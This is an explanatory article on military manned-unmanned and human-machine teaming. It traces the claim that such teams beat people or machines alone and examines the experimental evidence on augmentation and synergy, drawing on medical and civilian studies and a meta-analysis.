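# Manned-unmanned teaming: whether human-machine teams outperform people or machines alone, and for how long

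## What manned-unmanned teaming is and what is claimed for it

Manned-unmanned teaming, also called crewed-uncrewed teaming, is a military practice in which people in crewed vehicles or posts work with uncrewed vehicles on one task. The US Army aviation branch's definition, in its field manual FM 3-04 as quoted by the magazine Army Aviation, covers only helicopters and drones that manoeuvre together to make contact with an enemy, attack, scout or provide security. *Manned-Unmanned Teaming*, a conference paper by Brewer, Cerame and colleagues on the Army's robotic ground vehicles, defines the term more broadly to include soldiers, vehicles and sensors.

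The broader term "human-machine team" covers one or more people and one or more machines that produce a joint result, with or without a vehicle. In *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Nurkin and Siegel (2023) treat manned-unmanned teaming as one part of this category. The other part, which they consider much larger, is work with software that has no physical form. They also require the machine to make some decisions on its own, so a soldier with a radio would not count as a team.

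Defence officials give several reasons for building such teams, including the recurring claim that the team does better than either people or machines would alone.

### Three examples

In the oldest of the three main forms, a helicopter crew uses a drone's sensors. The US Army pairs its Apache attack helicopter with the Gray Eagle, a large drone. Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* (2015) describes the drone as, in effect, a remote extension of the helicopter's sensors, so the crew can find the enemy first and from farther away.

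The term "manned-unmanned teaming" covers everything from a crew watching a drone's video feed to a crew flying the drone from the cockpit of their own aircraft. The U.S. Army's *Eyes of the Army*, an April 2010 plan for 25 years of drone development, lists five levels of control, which come from a NATO standard. At level 1, the crew receives the drone's pictures second-hand, through ordinary communications channels. At level 2, the crew receives them directly from the drone. At level 3, the crew controls the camera or other payload while somebody elsewhere flies the drone. At level 4, the crew also flies the drone, except for take-off and landing, and at level 5 it handles those too.

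In another form of teaming, which Nurkin and Siegel describe as the "loyal wingman" concept, a fighter pilot assigns tasks to a handful of fairly cheap uncrewed aircraft but does not fly them. They fly ahead to scout, jam, strike or draw fire. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, explained the idea to reporters in 2015 using an example from Paul Kaminski, a former Pentagon official. The cockpit would have six knobs, each standing for an instruction, such as to search a given sector and fire if no friendly identification signal comes back. The pilot would turn the knobs for four wingmen and get on with the rest of the job. AFCEA, an association for military communications, reported on US Army experiments with the same form of teaming on the ground, in which a crew inside one armoured vehicle controls a second, robotic one.

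A planner teamed with AI software needs no vehicle. In 2025 the US Air Force ran an experiment in which American, Canadian and British operators used software to generate courses of action. A course of action is a proposed plan for a military problem, stating which forces do what and in what order. *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an account from the US military's own media service, DVIDS, gives the example of a bomber that could approach its target from several directions. Each direction has its own dangers and calls for different help from refuelling aircraft, reconnaissance and units that suppress air defences. The software works out many such combinations, and commanders carry out only some of them.

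### Ways of dividing the work

All of these officially count as teams, but the person has a different job in each. A quick way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

When the machine only advises, nothing happens until a person decides. The planning software lists options, and no aircraft moves until an officer picks one. Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, put the F-35 fighter's helmet in this class. Computers merge data from all around the aircraft into one display, and the pilot decides what to do.

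A person is usually said to be "in the loop" when the machine selects an action and waits for the person to approve it. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, give the example of C-RAM, a radar-controlled gun that US forces have used since 2010 against incoming rockets and mortar shells. The gun can find and destroy its targets unaided, but doctrine requires an operator to authorise each engagement to lower the risk of hitting friendly forces.

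A person who supervises the machine is "on the loop", meaning that the machine carries on unless they step in. The difference between supervision and approval can lie in the rules rather than the engineering, since a change in doctrine could move the same gun from one category to the other.

When a machine acts within set limits, a person has made the decisions beforehand. Israel's Iron Dome missile defence works out where each incoming missile will land and holds its fire if the spot is empty ground. Work accepted this arrangement because a person would not have time to respond. In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, delivered in Brussels in April 2016, he gave the example of sixty missiles arriving together, more than any human could sort out. Kaminski's knobs come close to this arrangement, although the person who turns them sits in a cockpit nearby.

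The machine can also direct the people. Sparrow and Henschke call such a team a minotaur, after the mythical creature with a bull's head on a man's body. Their civilian example is the Amazon warehouse, where handheld devices tell workers what to fetch and where to find it. They expect armies to adopt such teams because AI is already better at choosing routes and targets than robots are at crossing mud or clearing a building.

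Because of these differences, a finding that people improve the results of one arrangement may not hold for another. An officer who chooses among plans can apply judgement to every decision, while a person who sets the limits of a missile defence can affect the outcome only through those limits once the missiles are in the air.

### How the claim entered defence policy

By 2008 TRADOC, the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command, wanted crewed aircraft that could take full control of uncrewed ones, including launch and recovery. The planners behind the 2010 drone plan assumed that combining crewed and uncrewed systems would increase what the Army could do. They also assumed that greater autonomy would improve performance while reducing personnel, which is slightly at odds with the first assumption. Neither assumption implies that a team outperforms a machine alone.

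That step came in 2015, with what Work called the third offset strategy. In Pentagon usage, an offset is a way to deter a strong opponent without matching the size of its forces. The United States had relied on battlefield nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and on guided weapons and new sensors from the 1970s. Work wanted a third offset, against Russia and China, to draw on AI and autonomy. On 10 September 2015 he told a London audience that it would rest on "increased human-machine collaboration and combat-teaming", according to Defense News' *Human machine collaboration could be key to offset strategy* (2015).

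Work made the fuller case that November and December, using chess as his precedent. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, had lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, but in 2005 two amateurs with three personal computers won a tournament against grandmasters and machines. In the December speech, Work also separated two ideas that the word "teaming" tends to blur. He used "human-machine collaboration" for machines that help people decide, and "combat teaming" for people and uncrewed systems that operate together, as the Apache and the Gray Eagle do. The chess story is an example of collaboration. Chess players do not have to command a second vehicle, so extending the story to combat teaming requires a separate argument.

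The name that stuck, "centaur warfighting", came from Paul Scharre, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that Work had once headed. Scharre (2015) used it in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, a few days after Work's November speech. Chess players already called a person and a program acting as one player a centaur, after the creature that is half man and half horse. Scharre wrote that hybrid teams were the best players in chess "and they will be the best in combat as well". Sparrow and Henschke credit him with coining the phrase, though writers often attribute it to Work. Within a year the Pentagon had adopted it. *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'* (Rosenberg and Markoff, 2016), a New York Times report that American Security Today reprinted, described centaur warfighting as the officials' own term for the concept at the core of the new strategy.

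The claim was important to that strategy. Scharre told Breaking Defense that anyone can copy software without limit, whereas good people, training and doctrine are hard to reproduce. If teams beat machines, a country with better people keeps an edge even after its rivals have the same programs. Work also guessed that authoritarian governments would drift towards full automation because they distrust their own soldiers. He cited Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian general staff, who had predicted fully robotic units that could fight independently. By Work's reasoning, that would be a mistake that the United States could exploit.

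Work was more careful than some who repeated him. He made an exception for defence against cyberattacks and very fast missiles, where a person has no time to contribute. He also called the scheme a hypothesis, and in December 2015 he expected the next budget to include some $12 billion to $15 billion for war games, experiments and demonstrations to test it. DSIAC's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016) likewise quotes him as saying that the strategy "basically hypothesizes" a new era of collaboration and combat teaming. He warned against counting on a lasting advantage over Russia and China, which could buy the same commercial technology. In his speeches he hardly discussed the separate question of whether people would keep their value as the machines improved.

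Later documents extended the idea over decades. Route Fifty's *DOD's roadmap to integrated unmanned systems* (2018) summarises the Pentagon's plan for uncrewed systems from 2017 to 2042, in which machines progress from helping with single tasks to serving as "robotic wingmen" and eventually as nearly autonomous partners. People remain involved to the end but do less and less of the work. The U.S. Army (2026) still uses the older term in its technical standards for manned-unmanned teaming, the newer set of which allows one operator's station to work with several aircraft at once.

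In January 2026, Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist who leads a team at the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing, made one of the plainest statements of the claim. Discussing the previous year's planning experiments, she told the Dayton Daily News that human-machine teams "will be able to outperform any person or machine working independently" (*Air Force advances AI tools*). She was making a prediction, and she made no exceptions for speed or type of task.

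### The claim as an argument

Some reasons for teaming do not depend on this claim. Work insisted that people must make the decisions on lethal force, and he would presumably have insisted on it even if machines made them better. Commanders also want robots to go first into danger, which saves lives whether or not the robot does the job well. The claim about performance has to stand by itself, and it has four steps:

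1. People and machines have different strengths.
2. A team can use both sets of strengths.
3. So the team beats the machine alone, as well as the person alone.
4. This will stay true as machines improve.

The sections that follow test each step.

In *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (2024), Ryseff, an analyst at the research institute RAND, sets out nearly every step of the argument. He credits machines with handling masses of data, doing repetitive work accurately and reacting faster than any person can, and people with understanding context. In his example, a program may find a battalion of enemy vehicles in a photograph without understanding why their commander put them there. Work gave another version of the first step in 2015, arguing that algorithms learn from old data while a thinking enemy keeps changing its strategy.

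Ryseff argues that different strengths help only if somebody has designed the machine, and trained the people, so that each covers what the other misses. He gives the example of a program trained to spot roadside bombs. The easy way to train it is on poorly hidden bombs, which gives a high score, but the program then finds bombs that soldiers would have seen anyway. A program that found far fewer bombs, all of them invisible to soldiers, would score worse in testing but be more useful to the team.

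Even then, the third step does not necessarily follow. A person who can correct a machine can also overrule it when it is right, or correct it too late. The team does better only if the benefit of good interventions outweighs the harm from bad ones and from delay, and whether it does is an empirical question for each task. According to Sparrow and Henschke's summary, Scharre holds that it does in most cases.

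The fourth step is a forecast, and people who accept the first three disagree about it. Ryseff thinks people will remain the dominant partner because war is full of unspoken human knowledge that no data set will fully capture. Sparrow and Henschke expect the teams to last, but with machines leading many of them. Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force, argued in July 2026 that once a machine does a job better than a person, we should "let the AI do it" (Stassis, *‘Let the AI do it’*, 2026).

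## What it means for a team to beat both of its members

Researchers distinguish between two ways a human-machine team can improve performance. Augmentation means that the team does better than the person alone. Synergy, which some papers call complementarity, means that the team does better than either the person or the machine alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) define the terms this way in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, and add that people who talk about the potential of human-machine teams usually mean synergy, because without synergy they would just use the better of the two.

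In an experiment they describe, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, a program managed 73%, and people who saw the program's advice reached 69%. That is a large augmentation but not synergy, because the program alone was more accurate. With photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the program 73% and the team 90%, which is synergy.

### Why a test needs all three measurements

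Augmentation is easy to achieve when the machine is the better member. Steyvers and Kumar (2023) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that a person can then improve simply by accepting every answer the machine gives. If an army tests a headquarters before and after it receives new software and the results improve, the test has shown augmentation, but not how much, if anything, the officers added to the software's output.

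*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) found this pattern in all six clinical settings it reanalysed. Clinicians with AI help did better than clinicians without it but worse than the AI alone. A study that didn't test the AI alone would have shown only that AI help improved clinicians' performance in all six settings.

A study that leaves out people working alone has the opposite problem. Djinbachian, Haumesser and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Endoscopist Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps Assisted by Artificial Intelligence (CADx)*, randomly assigned colonoscopy patients to diagnosis by AI alone or by a doctor who had consulted the AI. This design can show what the doctor adds to the AI, but not whether doctors working unaided would have beaten both.

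To show synergy, researchers therefore have to measure the person alone, the machine alone and the team on the same task. Khosravi and Huo note that once an organisation has adopted a team, it sees only the team's results. Somebody then has to run the task again without the machine and again without the person, and each rerun takes expert time or computing. A planning staff's problem would have to be given to a second staff with no software, and an air mission would usually have to be rerun in a simulator.

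Vaccaro and colleagues had to exclude tasks that either the person or the machine could not do alone. If a drone can only watch, a helicopter crew that uses the drone's camera to find and attack a target beats the drone by default, so synergy requires no more than augmentation. Comparing the team with the machine is informative only when the machine could attempt the whole job.

### The correction identity

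Counting right answers shows where a team's advantage over its machine comes from. Suppose every answer in a set of cases is either right or wrong. Let *H*, *M* and *T* be the shares of cases that the person alone, the machine alone and the team get right, and let *B* be the share that both the machine alone and the team get right.

The team's remaining right answers are corrections: the machine was wrong, and the person's part in the team made the result right. The machine's remaining right answers are wrong overrides: the machine was right, and the person's part made the result wrong. Writing *c* for the share of corrections and *w* for the share of wrong overrides gives

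*T* = *B* + *c*

*M* = *B* + *w*

and therefore

*T* − *M* = *c* − *w*.

The team's accuracy minus the machine's accuracy equals the share of all cases in which people correct a machine error minus the share in which they replace a correct machine answer with a wrong one. This holds whenever each answer is either right or wrong, regardless of how the people think or how the machine works.

The same reasoning works for the person. Let *g* be the share of cases that the person alone would get wrong and the team gets right, and *l* the share that the person alone would get right and the team gets wrong. Then

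*T* − *H* = *g* − *l*.

Augmentation means that *g* is larger than *l*. Synergy also requires *c* to be larger than *w*.

Suppose a program correctly identifies the vehicles in 80 of 100 photographs. An analyst checks its work, fixes 12 of its 20 mistakes and wrongly rejects 9 of its right answers, so the team gets 83. If the analyst had rejected 13 right answers instead, the team would have got 79, despite fixing most of the program's mistakes. Stories about operators who caught a machine's error therefore do not establish much, because they are evidence about the mistakes operators fix, and cases where operators reject right answers tend to produce fewer stories.

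*w* also includes cases where the machine is right but the team fails because of delay, such as when a shell lands while the C-RAM gun is still waiting for its operator's approval.

### When the two conditions hold

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this bookkeeping into a set of conditions. They record whether the person's first answer, the machine's answer and the team's final answer were right, which gives eight possible patterns. Two of the conditions concern disagreements:

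- Human correction holds if, when the team sides with the person against the machine, the person is right more often than wrong.
- Algorithmic correction holds if, when the team sides with the machine against the person, the machine is right more often than wrong.

They also consider teams that never depart from an answer both members share. In such a team, the person was right from the start in every correction and wrong from the start in every wrong override. Human correction is then equivalent to *c* > *w*, and algorithmic correction to *g* > *l*. Synergy occurs if and only if both conditions hold.

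The result is simpler when one member is more accurate. If that member is the machine, any team that beats it also beats the person, so synergy depends only on human correction; if it is the person, synergy depends only on algorithmic correction. Campagner and colleagues also give a general version for teams that sometimes abandon an answer both members share, in which both kinds of correction must be large enough to outweigh any net harm from doing so.

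These theorems are exact because they restate the definition of synergy in terms of disagreements. They do not predict how people will behave, but they show an evaluator what to count. Campagner and colleagues counted these disagreements in seven sets of medical judgements. The percentages below are theirs, and the last two columns follow from their published counts.

| Task | Judgements | Person | Machine | Team | Corrections | Wrong overrides |
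|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 1,548 | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 | 249 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 840 | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 5,149 | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 | 702 |
| Endoscopy, inflamed lesions | 4,480 | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 | 360 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 4,336 | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 | 360 |
| Spinal X-rays | 288 | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 | 25 |
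| Colorectal endoscopy | 10,580 | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 | 424 |

All seven show augmentation. Only the last three show synergy.

#### Knee MRI

Twelve radiologists judged knee scans, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI system. With the advice, they corrected 203 of the system's wrong answers but overrode 249 of its right ones. The team therefore got 46 fewer of the 1,548 answers right than the system did alone, scoring 77% against its 80%. Compared with their own unaided answers, the radiologists corrected 47 and got 32 wrong that they had first gotten right, a net gain of 1 percentage point.

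The radiologists too often kept their own answer when the machine was right. In 284 cases only the machine was right at first, and the radiologist adopted its answer in just 46. In 223 cases only the radiologist was right at first, and the radiologist kept the right answer in 202. Altogether the radiologists kept their own answer over the machine's 440 times and were right in 202 of those, or 46%. Human correction improves on the machine alone only when the person is right in more than half of such cases.

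#### Colorectal endoscopy

This dataset comes from *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022). Twenty-one endoscopists watched 504 video clips of growths in the bowel and judged whether each growth was an adenoma, a type that can turn into cancer. At least two weeks later they watched the same clips with a commercial AI system's diagnosis on the screen.

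The team corrected 1,199 of the machine's wrong answers and overrode 424 of its right ones, a net gain of 775 correct answers in 10,580. This raised accuracy by 7 points, from the machine's 73% to the team's 80%. Compared with the endoscopists alone, the team gained 1,072 correct answers and lost 713, a net gain of a little over 3 points. When the endoscopists kept their own answer despite the machine's disagreement, they were right 79% of the time.

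They managed this partly because they could see signs of the machine's uncertainty. Its diagnosis could change from frame to frame, and the endoscopists treated a steady label as a sign of confidence. They were right to do so, since the machine was correct in 91% of cases where it looked very confident to them and 67% where it looked very unconfident. When their first answer had differed from the machine's, they switched to its diagnosis 89% of the time if it looked very confident and 28% if it looked very unconfident.

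The synergy is less certain than it appears from the counts, because the machine's score depends on who or what reads its output. The 73% is based on the endoscopists' readings and counts as errors all clips where they found the output uncertain or did not notice it. When an algorithm read the same output, with uncertain readings still counted as errors, the machine scored 79.3%, which cuts the team's lead over its better member from about 3 points to 1. Excluding uncertain readings raises the algorithm's figure to 84.5%, but that covers only the clips where the machine gave a definite answer, while the team had to give an answer for every clip.

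#### The dominance trap

The people were more accurate than the machine in the three datasets with synergy, and less accurate in the four without it. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They suggest that people can come to rely on a strong machine and stop making the corrections that synergy needs.

The counts reported for the four failures better fit another explanation, that the teams lost to their machines mainly because people trusted themselves too much. In all four, people kept their answer about 85% of the time or more when only they were right, but took the machine's answer in just 16% to 41% of cases when only it was right.

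The two most similar datasets suggest why it still matters when the machine is stronger than the people. The inflamed-lesion and ulcerative-colitis tests were parts of one large study and used simulated machines of nearly equal accuracy. In both, people adopted the machine's answer in about a third of the cases where only the machine was right. But people were better at judging colitis, where they alone were right in 635 cases and the machine alone in 519. With inflamed lesions, people alone were right in 397 cases and the machine alone in 534. A similar reluctance to adopt the machine's answer produced synergy with colitis and a narrow failure with inflamed lesions, which bears on what happens as machines improve.

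Seven medical datasets, several of them with simulated machines, are not enough to establish how common either mechanism is. But the pattern agrees with the much larger review by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which the average team beat people alone but not the better of its two members.

### Members that make the same mistakes

A person can correct a machine only in cases where the machine is wrong and the person is right. If a person and a machine are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, only the person is right in 16% of cases. A team that always sided with the right member would be right 96% of the time. If both members fail on exactly the same cases, the team would be right only 80% of the time, even with perfect judgement about whom to trust.

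Steyvers and Kumar use this to separate two kinds of failure. In the first, the members' errors overlap so much, or their accuracy differs so much, that no way of combining their answers would help. In the second, the potential exists but the person does not use it. The knee study is a clear example of the second kind, since at least one member was right in 95% of cases but the team was right in only 77%. In the colorectal study the corresponding ceiling was lower, at 87%, because both members were wrong on the same case about twice as often as expected by chance. Yet that team came much closer to its ceiling.

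Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proposes this ceiling as the benchmark, so that a team would have to beat the better member case by case. He proves that a team which only chooses between its members' answers can never meet this standard. The standard is useful for measuring wasted potential but too strict for deciding whether to keep a team, because a commander choosing between the team, the person and the machine does not know in advance which member will be right on which case.

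Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, measured how far the errors in human forecasts overlap with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. On a benchmark of questions about future events, the correlation between human and machine errors was 0.96, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly. Adding the machine's forecasts to well-adjusted human ones did not measurably improve accuracy. For predictions of the results of social science experiments, the correlation was only 0.22, and combining the forecasts cut the squared error by about 3%.

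Byun and Wilder then instructed the model to reason against the obvious answer. On the social science task, its own forecasts got worse, but its errors became negatively correlated with the human ones, and the combined forecast improved slightly more. This is a small, measured example of Ryseff's point that a less accurate machine can be a more useful partner, like the program that finds only the bombs soldiers miss. None of their other attempts made the correlation negative, so asking a model to think differently is not a dependable fix.

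Byun and Wilder's mathematical result explains why overlap is such a problem in practice. A person who knows exactly how a machine's errors relate to their own can benefit from any new information it provides. People rarely know this, especially with a new system or an unfamiliar enemy. Without that knowledge, they can be sure of gaining only if their errors and the machine's run in opposite directions, or if the machine is good enough, and they are poor enough, to make up for the overlap. Byun and Wilder describe this last case as a move towards automation.

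Shared information also misleads people about how much they know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and a machine each detect 70% of real cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. After one alarm, the chance of disease is only 6.5%. A second alarm based on separate evidence raises it to 83%. If both alarms rest on the same X-ray and the machine merely repeats what the doctor saw, the chance stays at 6.5%, but a doctor who treats them as independent will believe the higher figure. In the paper's model, this double counting can make an informative machine harmful to the person it advises. An intelligence analyst could make the same mistake with a program that studies the same satellite photograph.

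When a person and a machine make different errors, the person can help even if they are less accurate than the machine. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) studied how to combine human and machine classifications of images. According to Steyvers and Kumar's summary, a person and a machine together can outperform two people or two machines if the gap between their accuracies is below a threshold, which rises as their predictions become less correlated. In this method, a formula combines both answers, and nobody can overrule the result. A team in which a person has the final word may do much worse than its members' combined information would allow.

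### Fair baselines

A three-way comparison can still mislead if one side has advantages unrelated to teamwork, such as extra time. In the colorectal study, the team's score came from the endoscopists' second viewing of each clip. The team got 245 answers right that both the endoscopist and the machine had got wrong, and the machine's advice probably doesn't explain many of those. Some probably reflect a fresh look or inconsistency, which also produced 173 errors in cases that both had got right. A control group that watched the clips twice without AI would have separated the effect of the machine from that of the second viewing. Likewise, staffs planning with and without software should get the same amount of time.

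A fair comparison must also account for what information each side had. Suppose a team beats its software because the officer heard a radio report that nobody entered into the system. The officer improved the result, but typing in the report might have improved it as much. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) handles this well. In its stock-ordering experiment, the person alone, the language model alone and the team all started from the same conventional planning algorithm's recommendation and faced the same demand. The team scored 0.534, about 10% more than the 0.484 scored by the better of the two alternatives. In some settings, though, a test with strictly equal information would underrate the team, because it would remove a real human contribution, such as a pilot noticing things that no sensor records.

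A fair comparison should also account for money. A person costs salary, training and, in a vehicle, armour and life support, so the team should be compared with a machine that has had the same sum spent on better sensors, more computing or a second machine to check it. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) partly tests this. Human experts and language models had to pick out the real results of neuroscience studies from altered ones. The models were slightly more accurate, yet adding a person to a model helped more than adding a second model, because the same questions tended to be hard for the different models. This is good evidence for including people when their errors differ from the machine's. But the models were from the Llama 2 family, which is several generations old, and the researchers deliberately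 picked ones that were not far ahead of the experts. They also did not equalise costs.

Whether a human-AI team is the best choice can depend on how much weight the human's time is given. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) describes a program that decides whether AI, a radiologist or both together should read each chest X-ray. When the task was to detect cloudy patches in the lungs and there was no penalty for using the radiologist's time, the program involved a radiologist in 94% of cases. A penalty of 0.02 per use, on the scale of the study's performance score, reduced that to 54%, even though nobody's accuracy had changed. At 0.05 it was 8%, and at 0.10 the AI read every X-ray alone.

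A fair test of a team also requires people who have had a chance to learn to work with the machine, just as an air force would train pilots on a new aircraft before judging it by their results. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the 74 papers behind the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, found that most of the research gave participants little opportunity to learn when to trust the machine, such as through feedback on whether they had been right.

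Finally, small advantages take many trials to detect. Khosravi and Huo give a formula for the number of cases needed to show that a team beats both alternatives. Suppose corrections occur in 6% of cases and wrong overrides in 4%, and the comparison with the machine is the harder one to settle. By their formula, a study would need about 2,100 independent cases for an 80% chance of confirming the 2-point advantage. Halving the advantage roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. Planning software can work through that many problems in a laboratory, but a flight test of a few dozen sorties could detect only a very large effect.

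### Measures other than accuracy

Military teams are seldom judged on accuracy alone. Speed, aircraft losses, targets destroyed and spending may also matter, and a team can beat both of its members on one measure but not on another. For example, a crew that checks each target before a drone fires may reduce mistaken attacks but let more enemies escape.

The identity also holds if each case has a score instead of a right or wrong answer. The team's average advantage over the machine is then its total gain in the cases where it did better minus its total loss in the cases where it did worse, all divided by the number of cases. The size of the gains and losses now matters as well as their frequency. One correction that stops a missile from hitting a friendly airliner could outweigh a thousand slightly slower engagements, while one late approval could lead to the loss of a ship. An evaluator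 has to decide what each outcome is worth before adding them up, and the result can depend on that choice.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, raise further objections to using synergy as the only standard. Synergy is relative, so a poor operator and a poor machine can achieve it while still performing poorly together. It does not measure how much effort the improvement took. An overall gain can hide a loss in one group of cases, so a team that does better across a whole exercise might still do worse at night or against decoys. Evaluators can calculate synergy only after they know the right answers, so an operator in the middle of a mission has only the team's past record to judge by, and that record comes from conditions that may no longer apply.

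## What controlled experiments have found

Most controlled tests of human-machine teams come from civilian research, where researchers can fairly easily give the same task to people alone, a machine alone and both together. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. They registered their method in advance, searched 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported performance under all three conditions. These papers contained 106 experiments, which produced 370 results because many tested several kinds of help or scored performance in several ways.

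### A common scale

One experiment may count correct diagnoses while another rates the quality of a piece of writing. To compare them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

Hedges' *g* = *J* × (team's average − baseline's average) / *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation, pooled across the two groups, and *J* is a correction that stops small samples from exaggerating the difference. *J* is about 0.96 with 20 participants and 0.99 with 100. The baseline is the person alone for augmentation and the better member for synergy. (This *g* has no connection with the *g* in the correction identity.)

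A Hedges' *g* of −0.23 means the team scored 2.3 points lower than its baseline if individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### The average result

The average team scored 0.64 higher than people alone, a medium to large improvement, but 0.23 lower than its stronger member alone. On the measures the researchers chose, it would usually have been better to let the stronger member work alone.

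The averages for synergy differed between kinds of experiment:

| Experiments | Team compared with its better member (Hedges' *g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person stronger than machine | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Machine stronger than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
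| Parts of the task assigned in advance | 0.22 | −0.42 to 0.87 |

The average loss stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when Vaccaro and colleagues left out any one experiment or paper, so no single study accounts for it. They also found no sign of publication bias in the synergy results. The augmentation estimate of 0.64 is less certain because smaller studies reported larger gains, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished.

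Neither average is a good forecast for a particular team. Sampling error could explain only about 2% of the variation in the synergy results. The rest came from real differences between the experiments, and the biggest one Vaccaro and colleagues identified was whether the person or the machine performed better alone.

### When the machine is the stronger member

Teams gained when the person was the better performer and lost when the machine was. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. They illustrate this with the two experiments on hotel reviews and bird photographs described in the previous section. Both used the same interface, the same participant pool and an equally accurate machine. People were worse than the machine at spotting fake reviews but better at identifying birds, and only the bird experiment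 produced synergy.

The published averages allow a rough check of this explanation, if we assume that the person's and the machine's errors were unrelated and that the team was right whenever both members were right and wrong whenever both were wrong. Exactly one member would then have been right on about 48% of the reviews, and the team would have sided with that member about 60% of the time. Always accepting the machine's answer would have been correct in 69% of those cases. Exactly one member would have been right on about 36% of the bird photographs, and the team would have sided with that member 86% of the time.

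So people probably judged the machine's answers much better when they looked at birds, but their higher accuracy may not be the reason. Someone who sees a suggested label beside a photograph can look for the markings that would confirm it, while a well-written fake review contains little to check. Ease of checking could explain both why people classified birds well on their own and why they used the machine well.

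The wider pattern could also arise if people judged the machine equally well in every experiment but tended to favour their own answers. The colitis and inflamed-lesion tests in the previous section suggest that this habit can produce synergy when people are stronger than the machine and a loss when they are weaker.

The two explanations call for different training. If people misjudge a machine because they don't know the task well enough, they need more practice at the task. If they favour their own answers out of habit, more expertise may not help, and they need to see how often they are wrong when they overrule the machine.

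### Choosing and creating

About 85% of the results came from decision tasks, in which participants chose from a fixed set of options. Teams did worse than their better member on these tasks. On creation tasks, such as writing text or making an image, teams did slightly better than their better member, but there were only 34 such results and the gain was not statistically significant. The difference between the two kinds of task was significant.

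Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks suit human-machine teams because they combine insight with routine work. A person can supply the idea for a picture and let the machine fill in the details. But in most of the decision tasks, the person and the machine each produced a complete answer, and the person then chose between them. If they are right, staff officers who write a plan with software may be more likely to achieve synergy than a commander who picks from a finished list of courses of action. However, 34 results from civilian tasks are weak evidence for a forecast about military planning.

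### Over-reliance and under-reliance

A person with the final say can follow the machine when it is wrong (over-reliance, or automation bias) or reject it when it is right (under-reliance). Vaccaro and colleagues cite examples of both, but their averages can't show how much each contributed.

The radiologists in the knee-scan experiment clearly under-relied on the simulated AI. They usually kept their own answer when only the AI was right, and rarely gave up a right answer of their own.

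By contrast, endoscopists who judged growths in the bowel were more likely to abandon their own right answer than to fail to adopt the machine's. The counts that Campagner and colleagues published imply that only the endoscopist was right at first in 1,494 cases. In 540 of these (36%), the endoscopist gave a wrong answer after seeing the machine's. When only the machine was right at first, the endoscopist failed to adopt its answer in 251 of 1,078 cases (23%). Some of the changes in answers probably came from watching the clip a second time rather than from the machine.

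The endoscopists still achieved synergy, so a team can succeed even when its members rely on the machine far too much. Telling them to be more suspicious might have saved some of the 540 right answers they gave up, but it would also have risked losing some of the 827 cases in which they replaced a wrong answer with the machine's right one. For the radiologists, a warning about automation bias would probably have made matters worse. An armed force therefore needs to know whether its operators trust a machine too much or too little before it trains them to change.

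One possible remedy is for people to intervene only when they have a strong reason. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* cites an analysis of demand forecasts at four companies where staff could adjust an algorithm's figures. Small adjustments tended to make the forecasts less accurate, while large ones tended to improve them. Perhaps people made large changes when they had information the algorithm lacked, and small ones just to contribute something.

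### Explanations and confidence displays

Designers have often tried to help people judge when to rely on a machine by having it explain its answer or show a confidence score. In theory, a poor explanation or a low score should warn the person to look more closely. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither feature made a significant difference to how teams performed relative to people alone, or to the better of the person and the machine working alone. They suggested that researchers focus less on these features and more on how people and machines divide the work.

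Confidence information can still be useful. The endoscopists, for example, made good use of the steadiness of the machine's label. A display can help only if the machine's confidence matches its accuracy and people act on it, and an average over many displays can hide the ones that meet both conditions. The general evidence gives little reason to expect that explanations will make operators better judges of an AI system, so a supplier who promises this would need to show it in a test of that system.

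### What the early experiments left out

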